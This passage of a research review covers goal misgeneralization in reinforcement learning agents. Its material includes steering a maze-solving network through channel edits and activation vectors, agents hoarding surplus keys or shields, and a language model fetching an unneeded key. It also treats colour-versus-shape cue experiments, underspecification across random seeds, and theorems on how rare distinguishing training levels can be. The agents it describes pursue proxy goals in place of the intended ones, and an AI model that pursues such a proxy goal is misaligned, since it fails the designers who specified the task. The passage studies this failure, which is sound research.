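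The researchers tested whether the rest of the network uses these eleven channels by replacing their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in a different place, the mouse should behave as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the mouse's most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese but seem to carry something else as well.

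A second measure gives a less clear result. The researchers averaged the change in the probabilities of all moves over every open square of 30 mazes and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

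As predicted, only the cheese-tracking channels are sensitive to the location of the cheese. But replacing them has a larger effect than replacing other channels even when the cheese has not moved, which should not happen if they carry only its location. These results were weaker than Turner expected. One possible reason is that the average gives every square equal weight, so a decisive change at one junction barely affects it when nothing changes at many other squares.

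### Steering with one activation

The researchers then manually set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point corresponding to a chosen place in the maze, and let the rest of the network run normally. The mouse often went to that place and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted each square of the maze in turn. For each target, they took the probabilities that the policy gave to the moves on the direct route and computed their geometric mean:

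(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

This gives a typical probability per move, so long routes do not score lower just for being long. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised the average to 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

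These figures are per-move probabilities, not success rates. At 0.647 per move, a mouse would complete a ten-move route without deviating only about 1.3% of the time, although it might still arrive after pausing or turning back. When asked how often steering succeeds in the largest mazes, Turner guessed about 50% for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right, but said he had not calculated the rates.

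Steering the agent works best for places near the route from the start to the top-right corner and gets worse farther from it. Real cheese also attracts the agent less when it is far from that route, so the edit seems to act through the same mechanism as the cheese.

### Two vectors

The other method of steering changes all 32,768 activations at once. To compute what they call a cheese vector, the researchers run the network on two images of a maze with the mouse at the start. The images are identical except that only one contains cheese. The vector is the difference between the two sets of activations:

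cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

If a network had only two activations, with values (1, 3) when there was cheese and (0, 2) when there was none, the vector would be their difference, (1, 1). The researchers then subtract this vector at every step while the mouse moves through the maze. At the starting square, this must produce the activations of a maze without cheese, because they computed the vector there. At other squares it may not, so they have to test whether the method works.

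In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect does not come from disturbing the network in general. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

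Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one particular place. This would explain why subtracting it doesn't work for cheese elsewhere, and why adding it does nothing, since the network already registers the cheese. In several mazes, the mouse with the vector subtracted behaved exactly like a mouse in a maze without cheese. In a few others it did not, so the explanation is only approximately right.

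Turner, who supervised the project, also looked for a vector that would change how strongly the corner attracted the mouse. The highest square the mouse can reach on the right of a maze is often some way below the corner of the image. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when it could get closer to that corner. Turner therefore opened a path to the corner in a copy of a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from the copy's.

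Adding this top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. In some mazes where it had stopped at a dead end, it now reached the corner. The effect was often small or absent in small mazes, and subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect, adding all of it had a strong effect, and adding five times the vector did little more. At 20 times, the mouse's behaviour broke down. The vector often worked in mazes other than the one it came from, although a vector from a small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a large one.

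When the researchers both subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse tended to ignore the cheese and go to the corner. Turner also tested the cheese vector on the networks trained with other regions. It worked on all those that clearly pursued cheese, although less cleanly for the 14 by 14 region.

### A belief or a motive?

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader objected that it might only hold the agent's belief about where the cheese is. A person who is told that their lunch has been moved will walk to a different place, but they won't be any more or less hungry. Changing channel 55 could redirect the mouse in the same way.

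Turner replied that this belief is part of the motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the network's computation draws the mouse to a place that normally contains the cheese. He thinks any motivation will turn out to consist of simple operations that don't look like motives individually. Another reply in the discussion was that different cheese-tracking channels seem to promote the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. For instance, editing channel 42 had a much more local effect than editing channel 55 or 88. We would not expect channels that only stored a location to differ in this way.

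The objector accepted that motives must consist of simpler parts but saw a practical difference between editing an agent's beliefs and editing its values. An agent that makes complicated plans may respond unpredictably to a changed belief, so editing its beliefs would not give reliable control over what it does. Editing its values might, if it has a separate part that holds them. Turner agreed that redirecting a very capable agent by changing its beliefs was probably impractical and said he was more interested in how such circuits form.

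The experiments with the cheese vector favour the objector's reading. Subtracting the vector has nearly the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, and adding it does not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese. If the vector represented how much the agent valued cheese, adding it should make the agent more likely to go to the cheese and subtracting it should make the agent less likely to, wherever the cheese was.

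The top-right vector is a better candidate for a motive, and Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner. But it comes from two mazes with different walls, so it might instead carry the information that a path to the corner is open. The vector also works in other mazes, but this does not rule out that explanation. To isolate a motive, an experiment would need to change how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse without changing the network's information about the maze or the cheese.

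Another reader suggested a way to find where the network shifts from perceiving to planning its moves. Subtracting the cheese vector from the input image would erase the cheese, so the method should keep working in the layers that interpret the image and fail where planning starts.

### How far the pull reaches

A later experiment on the same network measured the cheese's influence in 15-by-15 mazes with no inner walls. The cheese strongly changed the mouse's preferred moves when the mouse was close to it, but hardly changed them when the mouse was further away. The cheese's effect on the later layers of the network fell sharply once the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal.

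Yet the network contained information about the cheese at every distance. A simple classifier could tell without error whether the maze contained cheese, using the activations of any one of most layers. In the layer with the eleven cheese-tracking channels, a single activation was enough for high accuracy. Accuracy was still about 90% at the output that gives the move probabilities.

This bears on the dispute about beliefs and motives. If the network detects distant cheese but this does not affect the mouse's moves, then the network must do something more than locate the cheese before the mouse goes there, and this further step depends on distance. The evidence is limited, though, because a classifier may pick up information that the network never uses. The agent also never saw a maze without walls in training, and in the middle of these empty mazes it showed no clear preference even for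 the top-right corner.

### Signals that fail outside the training region

Another follow-up examined the last convolutional layer, just before the network combines its information into a choice of move. It compared mazes that differed only in a single wall, which determined whether the route to the cheese led up or right. Some channels responded very differently to the two layouts. High total activation in channel 121 was associated with a route that led up, and high total activation in channel 73 with one that led right.

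In training, these signals were reliable. When the mouse was on a decision square and channel 73 was highly active, the cheese was to the right in 98% of full-sized mazes with cheese in the training region. When the cheese was outside that region, it was to the right in only 33% of mazes, but the mouse still went right 98% of the time. In most of these cases, the route to the corner led right. The later layers responded to the signal as they had in training, even though it now often indicated the way to the corner rather than the cheese. The gap between 98% and 33% may be somewhat exaggerated, because decision squares in the first group of mazes are also closer to the cheese and the corner.

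Setting channel 121 to zero showed that its signal contributes to the misplaced goal. In 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found the cheese 40% of the time with the normal network and 52% with the channel switched off. Switching it off is not a general fix, because routes to the bottom-right corner rarely require going up and the mouse can do without the signal in these mazes.

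The experiment shows that the final layers treat a signal that means "up" the same way inside and outside the training region, so the failure must arise earlier, where the network produces the signal. It is still unclear why the route to the corner activates these channels. The agent may have learned to go to the corner first and to the cheese only later. Once it was reaching the cheese in nearly every training episode, removing the older tendency would have gained it little extra reward. Researchers could test this by repeating the analysis on copies of the network saved during training.

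### A policy that can be read

Much of this investigation is necessary because nobody can read a goal from millions of weights. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) instead trains a policy in the form of a decision tree, which chooses an action by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. Marton's *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the same method, SYMPOL, in more detail.

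Decision trees are hard to train by gradient methods because a small change in a threshold usually has no effect and occasionally switches the answer. SYMPOL uses the hard yes-or-no answers when the agent acts but treats them as smooth when it computes the updates, so PPO can train the tree directly. The critic remains an ordinary neural network.

SYMPOL's agents are themselves trees, with about 50 nodes on average. An older approach trains a neural network and then fits a tree to its behaviour, but that tree may act differently from the network, so a reader could study a rule that the agent does not follow.

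The researchers trained such a tree on DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal that is always in the same corner. The tree solved the task consistently, but when they read it, they saw immediately that it had not captured the actual task. The agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava, which confirmed this. They then retrained the agent with both in random positions.

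Here the researchers found the fault by reading the policy, before testing it in any changed level. With the maze network, researchers had to run tests in thousands of mazes to establish roughly when the mouse goes to the cheese, and most of the network's workings are still unexplained. But the method suits tasks with a modest number of meaningful features, and Marton acknowledges that tree-based models struggle with complex inputs such as images.

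The researchers present this case as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck looks more like a capability failure, unless further tests show that the agent is still pursuing some other goal.

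## Keys and shields: objects that are useful but not rewarded

In CoinRun and the maze game, the proxy was a place that happened to coincide with the reward. A proxy can also be a means to the reward, such as a key that opens a chest. An agent that fetches keys does what the designer wants as long as it needs them, but not if it keeps fetching them after they have become useless.

In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a game to test for this. Koch, Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting Heist, one of the Procgen games, and trained an agent on it. They reported the work in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues. According to the Procgen documentation, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the player in Heist searches a maze for keys to coloured locks and steals the gem behind them.

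In Keys and Chests, chests replace the locks and the gem. The agent picks up a key by touching it. If it then touches a chest, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes have twice as many keys as chests. Barnett expected the agent to learn to collect keys, because chests were so common in training that it would run into one on the way to almost every key.

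### Surplus keys

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use at most half of them. Occasionally it also pursued keys it already had. The game displays these as icons in the top-right corner of the image, and the agent sometimes tried to reach them for the rest of the episode while chests remained unopened. Because the network is convolutional, it may process an icon much like a key in the maze. The display would also have been fuller than in training, where the agent could soon use each key to open one of the many chests.

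Koch and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. But an agent whose goal was to collect all the keys and then open all the chests would behave much the same until it had the last key. Koch and colleagues report the behaviour with words such as "routinely" and "occasionally", without counts, which makes it hard to choose between the two descriptions. Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two scripted ones, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. That would show how close the agent comes to each goal.

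### Why scarcity matters

Opening a chest uses up a key, so the agent can open at most n chests, where n is the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | n | 2n |
| Chests | 2n | n |
| Most chests the agent can open | n | n |
| Share of keys that can lead to a reward | All | Half |
| Share of chests that can give a reward | Half | All |

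In training, an agent that picks up a key can almost always use it to get a reward, and it never has more keys than there are closed chests. Suppose there are n keys and 2n chests in total, and the agent has collected k keys and opened j chests. It then holds k − j keys, and 2n − j chests are still closed, so the closed chests outnumber its keys by 2n − k. This difference is always at least n, because k cannot be larger than n. A sensible agent would stop collecting keys once it had one for every closed chest, but an agent in training never has that many, so it loses nothing by lacking this rule.

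PPO can reinforce picking up a key even though the key itself earns no reward, because the critic learns to predict more reward once the agent has a key, a prediction that is accurate in training. Similarly, in animals, a signal that reliably comes before food can become a conditioned reinforcer, meaning that the signal becomes rewarding in itself.

Koch and colleagues point out that collecting keys is not a perfect proxy for opening chests. An agent that ignored chests would open only those it happened to touch, whereas an agent that ran to the wall in the original CoinRun levels always got the coin. The trained agent must therefore have also learned something about chests.

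### What a detour costs

Discounting gives the agent some reason to spend its keys promptly. Take a test maze with two chests and four keys, a reward of 1 per chest and a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that collects only the keys it needs might open the chests at steps 30 and 40. An agent that collects all four keys first might open them at steps 50 and 60. Their returns are

0.99³⁰ + 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.74 + 0.67 = 1.41

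0.99⁵⁰ + 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.61 + 0.55 = 1.15

so the detour costs about 18% of the return. But Koch and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999. With that value the returns are 1.93 and 1.89, and the detour costs only 2%. A similar delay in training would have cost just as little, so the agent had hardly any incentive to open a chest before going for the next key.

The agent's average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training. If n is the same in both, a perfect agent would open the same number of chests, and even a delay of 100 steps would reduce the return by less than 10%. So extra trips for keys probably explain only a small part of the drop, and most of it must come from chests that the agent never opened. Some of these failures may be due to the display. An agent stuck in front of an icon it cannot reach is still pursuing keys in a sense, but not competently, which makes Keys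 and Chests a less clean case of goal misgeneralization than CoinRun.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure just by letting an agent run for longer than it had in training. Their monster gridworld is 14 by 14 squares and starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple. It loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The agent can carry up to ten shields. It can't rely on running away, because each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

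The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten random seeds for each length, until their performance stopped improving. They dropped the best and the worst seed for each length and ran the other eight agents for 100 episodes of 200 steps each.

Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps. Later, a trained agent has often destroyed them all, and an agent trained on 25-step episodes then faces a situation it has hardly ever seen. These agents kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. They did not ignore apples altogether, so their goal lay somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the same rate as an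 agent that moved at random.

Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to the monster-free situations in the longer episodes. This is probably right, although a longer episode also gives the agent more time to use a shield. Training agents on 25-step episodes that sometimes start without monsters would remove this difference in time.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and neglect something useful because it earns no reward. In another of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down, and standing trees help new ones to grow. With n trees standing, out of a maximum of ten, the chance that a new one appears is

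r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The chance of a new tree growing is about 29% with nine trees, 9% with one and one in a million with none. As the agent became better at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the grid and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave trees standing when few remained, because its training never stopped, whereas the agents with surplus keys and shields had finished training. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never came back, and more training could not help.

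### A key without a door

Language models can also go after keys they don't need. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. With the door removed but the key left in place, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the others went towards the key.

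In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. To tell whether it preferred the key, we would need to know how often it took the same route when the key was absent. The paths with and without the key also differed considerably, but paths can differ between two runs of the same grid because the model samples its moves at random.

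The researchers did not train the model on this task, so the result is not evidence of how the number of keys in training affects an agent. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, which may have been enough to make the key seem valuable.

Shah and colleagues report a closer parallel in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. Asking had been useful in every example, just as collecting another key was useful in every training maze.

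### Sooner, more often or simpler

In the 2022 version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys, instead of learning when it needs them, because keys are less sparse than the reward. An agent that counted keys as successes would have successes more often. Simplicity, their other general reason for learning a proxy, could apply here too. They did not test either explanation on this game, but the game's design is evidence against some versions of them.

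Keys are favoured in training by their reliability, since every key can lead to a reward but only half of the chests can. They have no advantage in number, because there are twice as many chests. A successful agent also doesn't collect many more keys than it opens chests, because each key opens one chest. The agent gets the key first, but PPO gives the most direct credit to the moves just before a reward. With Koch and colleagues' settings, an unexpected reward 20 steps after the agent takes a key counts only about 35% as much towards that move as towards the move that opens the chest. The critic can make up the difference, but only after it has learned that keys lead to rewards.

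The agents' preference for shields is even harder to explain by timing or frequency. The gridworld starts with as many apples as shields, and only apples give reward, which they do immediately. But shields can be worth more than apples while there are monsters. In one episode that Shah and colleagues illustrate, an agent without a shield lost 4 points in three steps. So it made sense for the agents to prefer shields in the first 25 steps, and their only failure was not learning when to stop preferring them.

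Simplicity fits both experiments better. "Collect keys" is a simpler rule than "collect keys until you have one for every closed chest", and both rules work equally well in training. The same is true of shields as long as there are monsters. This also explains why longer training episodes helped, because an agent following the simpler rule then collected fewer apples. The Gopher result also supports this explanation, since the model received no rewards during the task, so a dense proxy reward cannot explain its needless questions. But this explanation is easy to apply after the fact, and it would be more convincing if someone had measured simplicity independently and used it to predict what an agent would do.

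An experiment could separate the three explanations by keeping keys scarce in every training maze, changing one factor at a time, and counting the surplus keys the agent collects in the test mazes.

| Explanation | Change in training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Density: keys come more often than rewards | One key opens three chests, or one chest needs three keys | More surplus keys when a chest needs three |
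| Frequency: the agent meets keys often | Only some mazes have keys, and the chests in the others are unlocked | Fewer surplus keys when fewer mazes have them |
| Simplicity: keys are easy to recognise | Keys have a colour of their own, or only a combination of colour and shape identifies them | More surplus keys when colour is enough |

The changes would have side effects. Unlocked chests, for example, would also make chests a more reliable sign of reward. The researchers would also have to check that all the agents were equally good at opening chests in training, since an agent that had trouble recognising keys might collect fewer of them for that reason alone.

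Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built a grid version of the game with either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, but they used it to study how rare distinguishing levels can be. Shah and colleagues end their paper by calling for more systematic work of this kind, such as estimating what fraction of the features fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when they change.

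## Colour or shape: two cues on the same object

In another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each training maze, so position was useless as a cue. The agent could recognise the line by its colour, its shape or both. In the test mazes, the researchers replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

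In CoinRun, the reward function shows which goal was intended, because it still rewards the coin when the coin moves. Here it rewards reaching a yellow line, and neither test object is a yellow line. The result therefore counts as goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted lines, but not if the designer wanted yellow objects.

### Objects a few pixels wide

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to examine this result. They started with the original code and noticed a problem with the images. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half and the gem in about 20%. When visible, the objects were one to four coloured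 pixels. The gem and the original line were also slightly different shades of yellow.

The agent sometimes couldn't see the line, so 50% is the wrong baseline for the 89%. Suppose that the two objects vanish independently, that an agent that sees only one object goes to it, and that an agent that sees neither is equally likely to reach either one first. An agent with no preference would then choose the gem in 65% of mazes, and one that always preferred the gem would choose it in 85%. By this rough calculation, the agent did prefer the gem, but the missing lines made the preference look stronger than it was.

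The line must often have been invisible in training too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a search routine, like following the left-hand wall, for such mazes.

### A hundred copies of one training run

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares. It has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours, with shapes that remain visible in the agent's image. Training an agent takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

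They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured skill by the average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by the share of levels in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

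Most of the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but were just as skilful. When the researchers tested the same agents with a green line instead of a red one, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Someone testing only one agent with a green line could have reported a preference for either colour or shape, depending on the seed.

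### Red, green and blue

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the agent receives colours. The image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light at each pixel. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line on a black background appears in both of those channels. An agent can learn to find the line using either channel, and it receives the same reward in both cases.

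The choice of channel matters only when the test objects have different colours. The table shows which objects are visible in each channel on a black background.

| Test objects | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Blue line and yellow gem | Gem only | Gem only |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

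An agent that relies on the green channel should choose the gem over a red line, because the line isn't visible in that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents using the green channel were the ones that preferred the green line to the gem. But both of those objects are visible in the green channel, so something else must make the line more attractive, and the obvious candidate is its shape. Their conclusion that agents detect the goal through an arbitrary colour channel is therefore compatible with agents also learning something about shape.

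The first 100 agents had trained on textured backgrounds, which are not equally bright in all three colour channels. The researchers suspected that this was why the red and green lines gave such different results. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two colours became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference.

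If the choice of channel explains the agents' behaviour, those that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, but the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned both cues and given more weight to shape.

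Another experiment fits the explanation poorly. The researchers trained agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible in only one colour channel, so they expected no goal misgeneralization. Yet when they tested 100 of these agents with a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers say they can't explain this. In other tests, these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated them as walls. The green in the yellow line might have made some agents avoid it too, but this is conjecture.

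### Many policies, one reward

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the general problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. For agents, we can write the set of such policies as

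F* = { π : J(π) ≥ J_best − ε }

where J(π) is the average return of policy π on the training distribution, J_best is the highest return that any policy achieves there, and ε is a difference too small to matter. A policy that looks for yellow, one that looks for lines and one that looks for bright pixels in the green channel can all belong to F*. Besides the architecture and the seed, the encoding of the input helps to decide which of them training finds.

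D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a model must use a spurious cue to get the best training score, where we would expect all copies of the model to fail in the same way. With underspecification, a model with the right behaviour may score just as well in training, but nothing guarantees that training will find it. The researchers tested for this by retraining models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the random seed. The copies did equally well on ordinary test data but differed in tests designed to separate the cues.

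Underspecification doesn't always make agents trained with different seeds behave differently. The CoinRun agents, for example, learned the same misplaced goal across several seeds. In the small maze, the seed made little difference to most agents when the line was red but a large difference when it was green. Agents that all agree on one test may therefore have learned different things.

### What one trained agent can show

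Testing an agent on more levels makes its own preference more certain, but says nothing about what another training run would produce. If we train A agents and test each on n levels, the variance of their average preference is roughly

σ²/A + p(1 − p)/(A × n)

where σ² is the variance between agents and p is a typical agent's probability of choosing the object. With one agent, the first term stays the same however large n becomes. Suppose that half of all agents choose the line 80% of the time and the other half 20%. The standard deviation between agents is then 30 percentage points, while the sampling error for one agent tested on 1,000 levels is only 1.3 points. The same applies to the 102 choices in the original experiment.

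*Why2Speak* (2026) found this problem in a different reinforcement learning task. Three runs with the same reward gave estimates of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the same effect on behaviour. Each estimate was statistically significant compared with the run's own controls, so a researcher with only one run could have reported a positive or negative effect, depending on the run.

A few extra training runs can reveal common differences between agents but are likely to miss rare ones. If agents were evenly split between two goals, three runs would all agree a quarter of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels. Only one highly skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A team that trained ten agents would have only about a 2% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one agent out of 500.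 The researchers searched the results of 11 tests for unusual agents, so it isn't surprising that they found some. But each test used 1,000 levels, so this agent's preference is unlikely to be a sampling error.

One agent is enough to show that a failure can happen, or to study how that particular network works, as in the analysis of the cheese-tracking channels. But showing that a training set-up produces a certain goal, or that agents prefer colour to shape, requires many training runs.

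### Why other agents followed shape

In 2026, Brown and Young trained maze agents that mostly followed shape rather than colour. Brown and Young attribute this to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, but studies of image classifiers have produced conflicting evidence about those biases.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained classifiers on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the label equally well, then tested them on images in which the cues conflicted. Three quite different architectures all relied on colour far more than on any other cue, and the results varied little over ten random starts. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favour simple cues because many more settings of their weights implement them. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a network can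 identify a colour from a single pixel, which makes colour simple to detect.

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found a preference for shape in image classifiers, which Brown and Young cite in support of their result. But those classifiers had been trained on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, whereas Brown and Young's agents started with random weights and saw only mazes. The strength of the classifiers' preference also varied greatly between seeds. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested classifiers on negative images, which keep the shapes but change the colours. Classifiers with similar accuracy on normal images differed widely in accuracy on the negatives, so the researchers concluded that convolutional networks have no intrinsic preference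 for shape.

The maze experiments differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze size in squares | 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 | 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 |
| Width of a square in the agent's image | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Colour of the goal in training | Yellow | Yellow, red or white | Red, blue or black |
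| Network | Deep residual network | Deep residual network | Three convolutional layers |
| Agents per set-up | Several | 100 or more | 1 |

No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so any explanation is conjecture. Image size probably contributed to the original result, since an object of one to four pixels has a colour but hardly any shape. But image size can't be the whole explanation, because most agents in the small maze also chose the yellow gem over the red line, even though the shapes there were easy to see.

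The background may be more important. On a black background, changing an object's colour can make it invisible in the channel an agent relies on. Brown and Young's floor can't have been black, because their agents learned to find black objects. If it was white, a red object would appear dark in the green and blue channels, and a blue object would appear dark in the red and green channels, so the two would differ only in shape in the green channel. Any two of the colours they used would both appear dark in at least one channel, which would make it easier for an agent to follow a familiar shape in a new colour.

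The choice of objects also matters, since one of Brown and Young's agents, trained on a red diamond, strongly preferred red objects but only weakly preferred diamonds. A line and a gem may favour shape less than a cross and a ring do. The networks differ too, but Scimeca and colleagues found the same preference for colour in three architectures, which is some evidence that the networks don't explain the difference. Chance is unlikely to explain Brown and Young's overall result, because it holds on average over many agents, but it could explain any particular agent's preferences, because each set-up used only one seed.

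Researchers could separate the effects of background and network by training both kinds of network on both black and white backgrounds. At the training speed of the small maze, training 100 agents for each of the four combinations would take about 270 hours on a graphics processor, which is less time than seven training runs of the original experiment.

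## How rare the distinguishing levels can be

In the colour and shape experiments, the competing cues never separated during training, but in CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels separated them and greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. A designer who hopes that varied training will include enough such levels needs to know how rare they can be before an agent fails to learn from them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this by proving two theorems and training agents in three gridworlds.

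### Defining the levels

Take one level, an intended goal and a proxy goal. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example, since the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. The level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than C under the intended goal:

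V(π) < V_best − C

Here V(π) is the policy's expected return in that level under the intended goal, and V_best is the highest expected return any policy can achieve there. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a maze with the cheese away from the corner is usually C-distinguishing for a C close to 1, because a mouse could run to the corner and stay there without touching the cheese.

The words "at least one" make the definition broad. If walls cut off the corner, no policy can reach it, so all policies are equally good for the proxy goal, including one that avoids the cheese. The maze therefore counts as distinguishing, even though a mouse trying to reach the corner might come across the cheese anyway. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing.

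If C is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing, but if C is larger, some levels are neither. For example, in the game with keys and chests, a trip for a surplus key may delay the next chest by only a few steps, which lowers the agent's return by less than C.

In the theorems, a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and this share rises to β after training. The main concern is the case where C-distinguishing levels are very rare during training (α close to 0) but make up nearly all levels afterwards (β close to 1).

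### A policy that ignores the cheese can be nearly optimal

Training rarely finds the very best policy. The theorems represent this with a tolerance ε, so that training may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Theorem 1 assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that α ≤ ε. Under these conditions, there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best average return in training
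- is optimal for the proxy goal after training
- falls short of the best average return after training by more than βC

For example, let α be 1% and ε be 0.02, or 2% of the highest possible return. A mouse that always runs to the corner does as well as possible in 99 mazes out of 100. In the remaining maze it loses at most 1, so its average loss is at most 0.01, half the tolerance. If 90% of the later mazes are distinguishing with C = 0.9, the same mouse can lose more than 0.81 on average.

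A policy that loses more than C in every distinguishing level loses more than αC on average in training, so it is no longer nearly optimal once αC exceeds the tolerance ε. With ε = 0.02, this happens when α is above about 2.2% if C = 0.9, but only when α is above 20% if C = 0.1. To rule out such a policy, distinguishing levels must therefore be much more common if pursuing the proxy goal loses little reward in each of them.

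Even then, the argument rules out only policies that fail in all the distinguishing levels. A mouse that finds the cheese in half of these levels loses half as much as one that finds it in none, so it can stay within the tolerance at up to about twice the α.

Theorem 1 shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not that it is likely. A mouse that always takes the shortest route to the cheese is also within the tolerance for any α, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one mouse rather than the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left inductive bias out of the theorem, so only experiments can show which policy training tends to produce.

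### Three gridworlds

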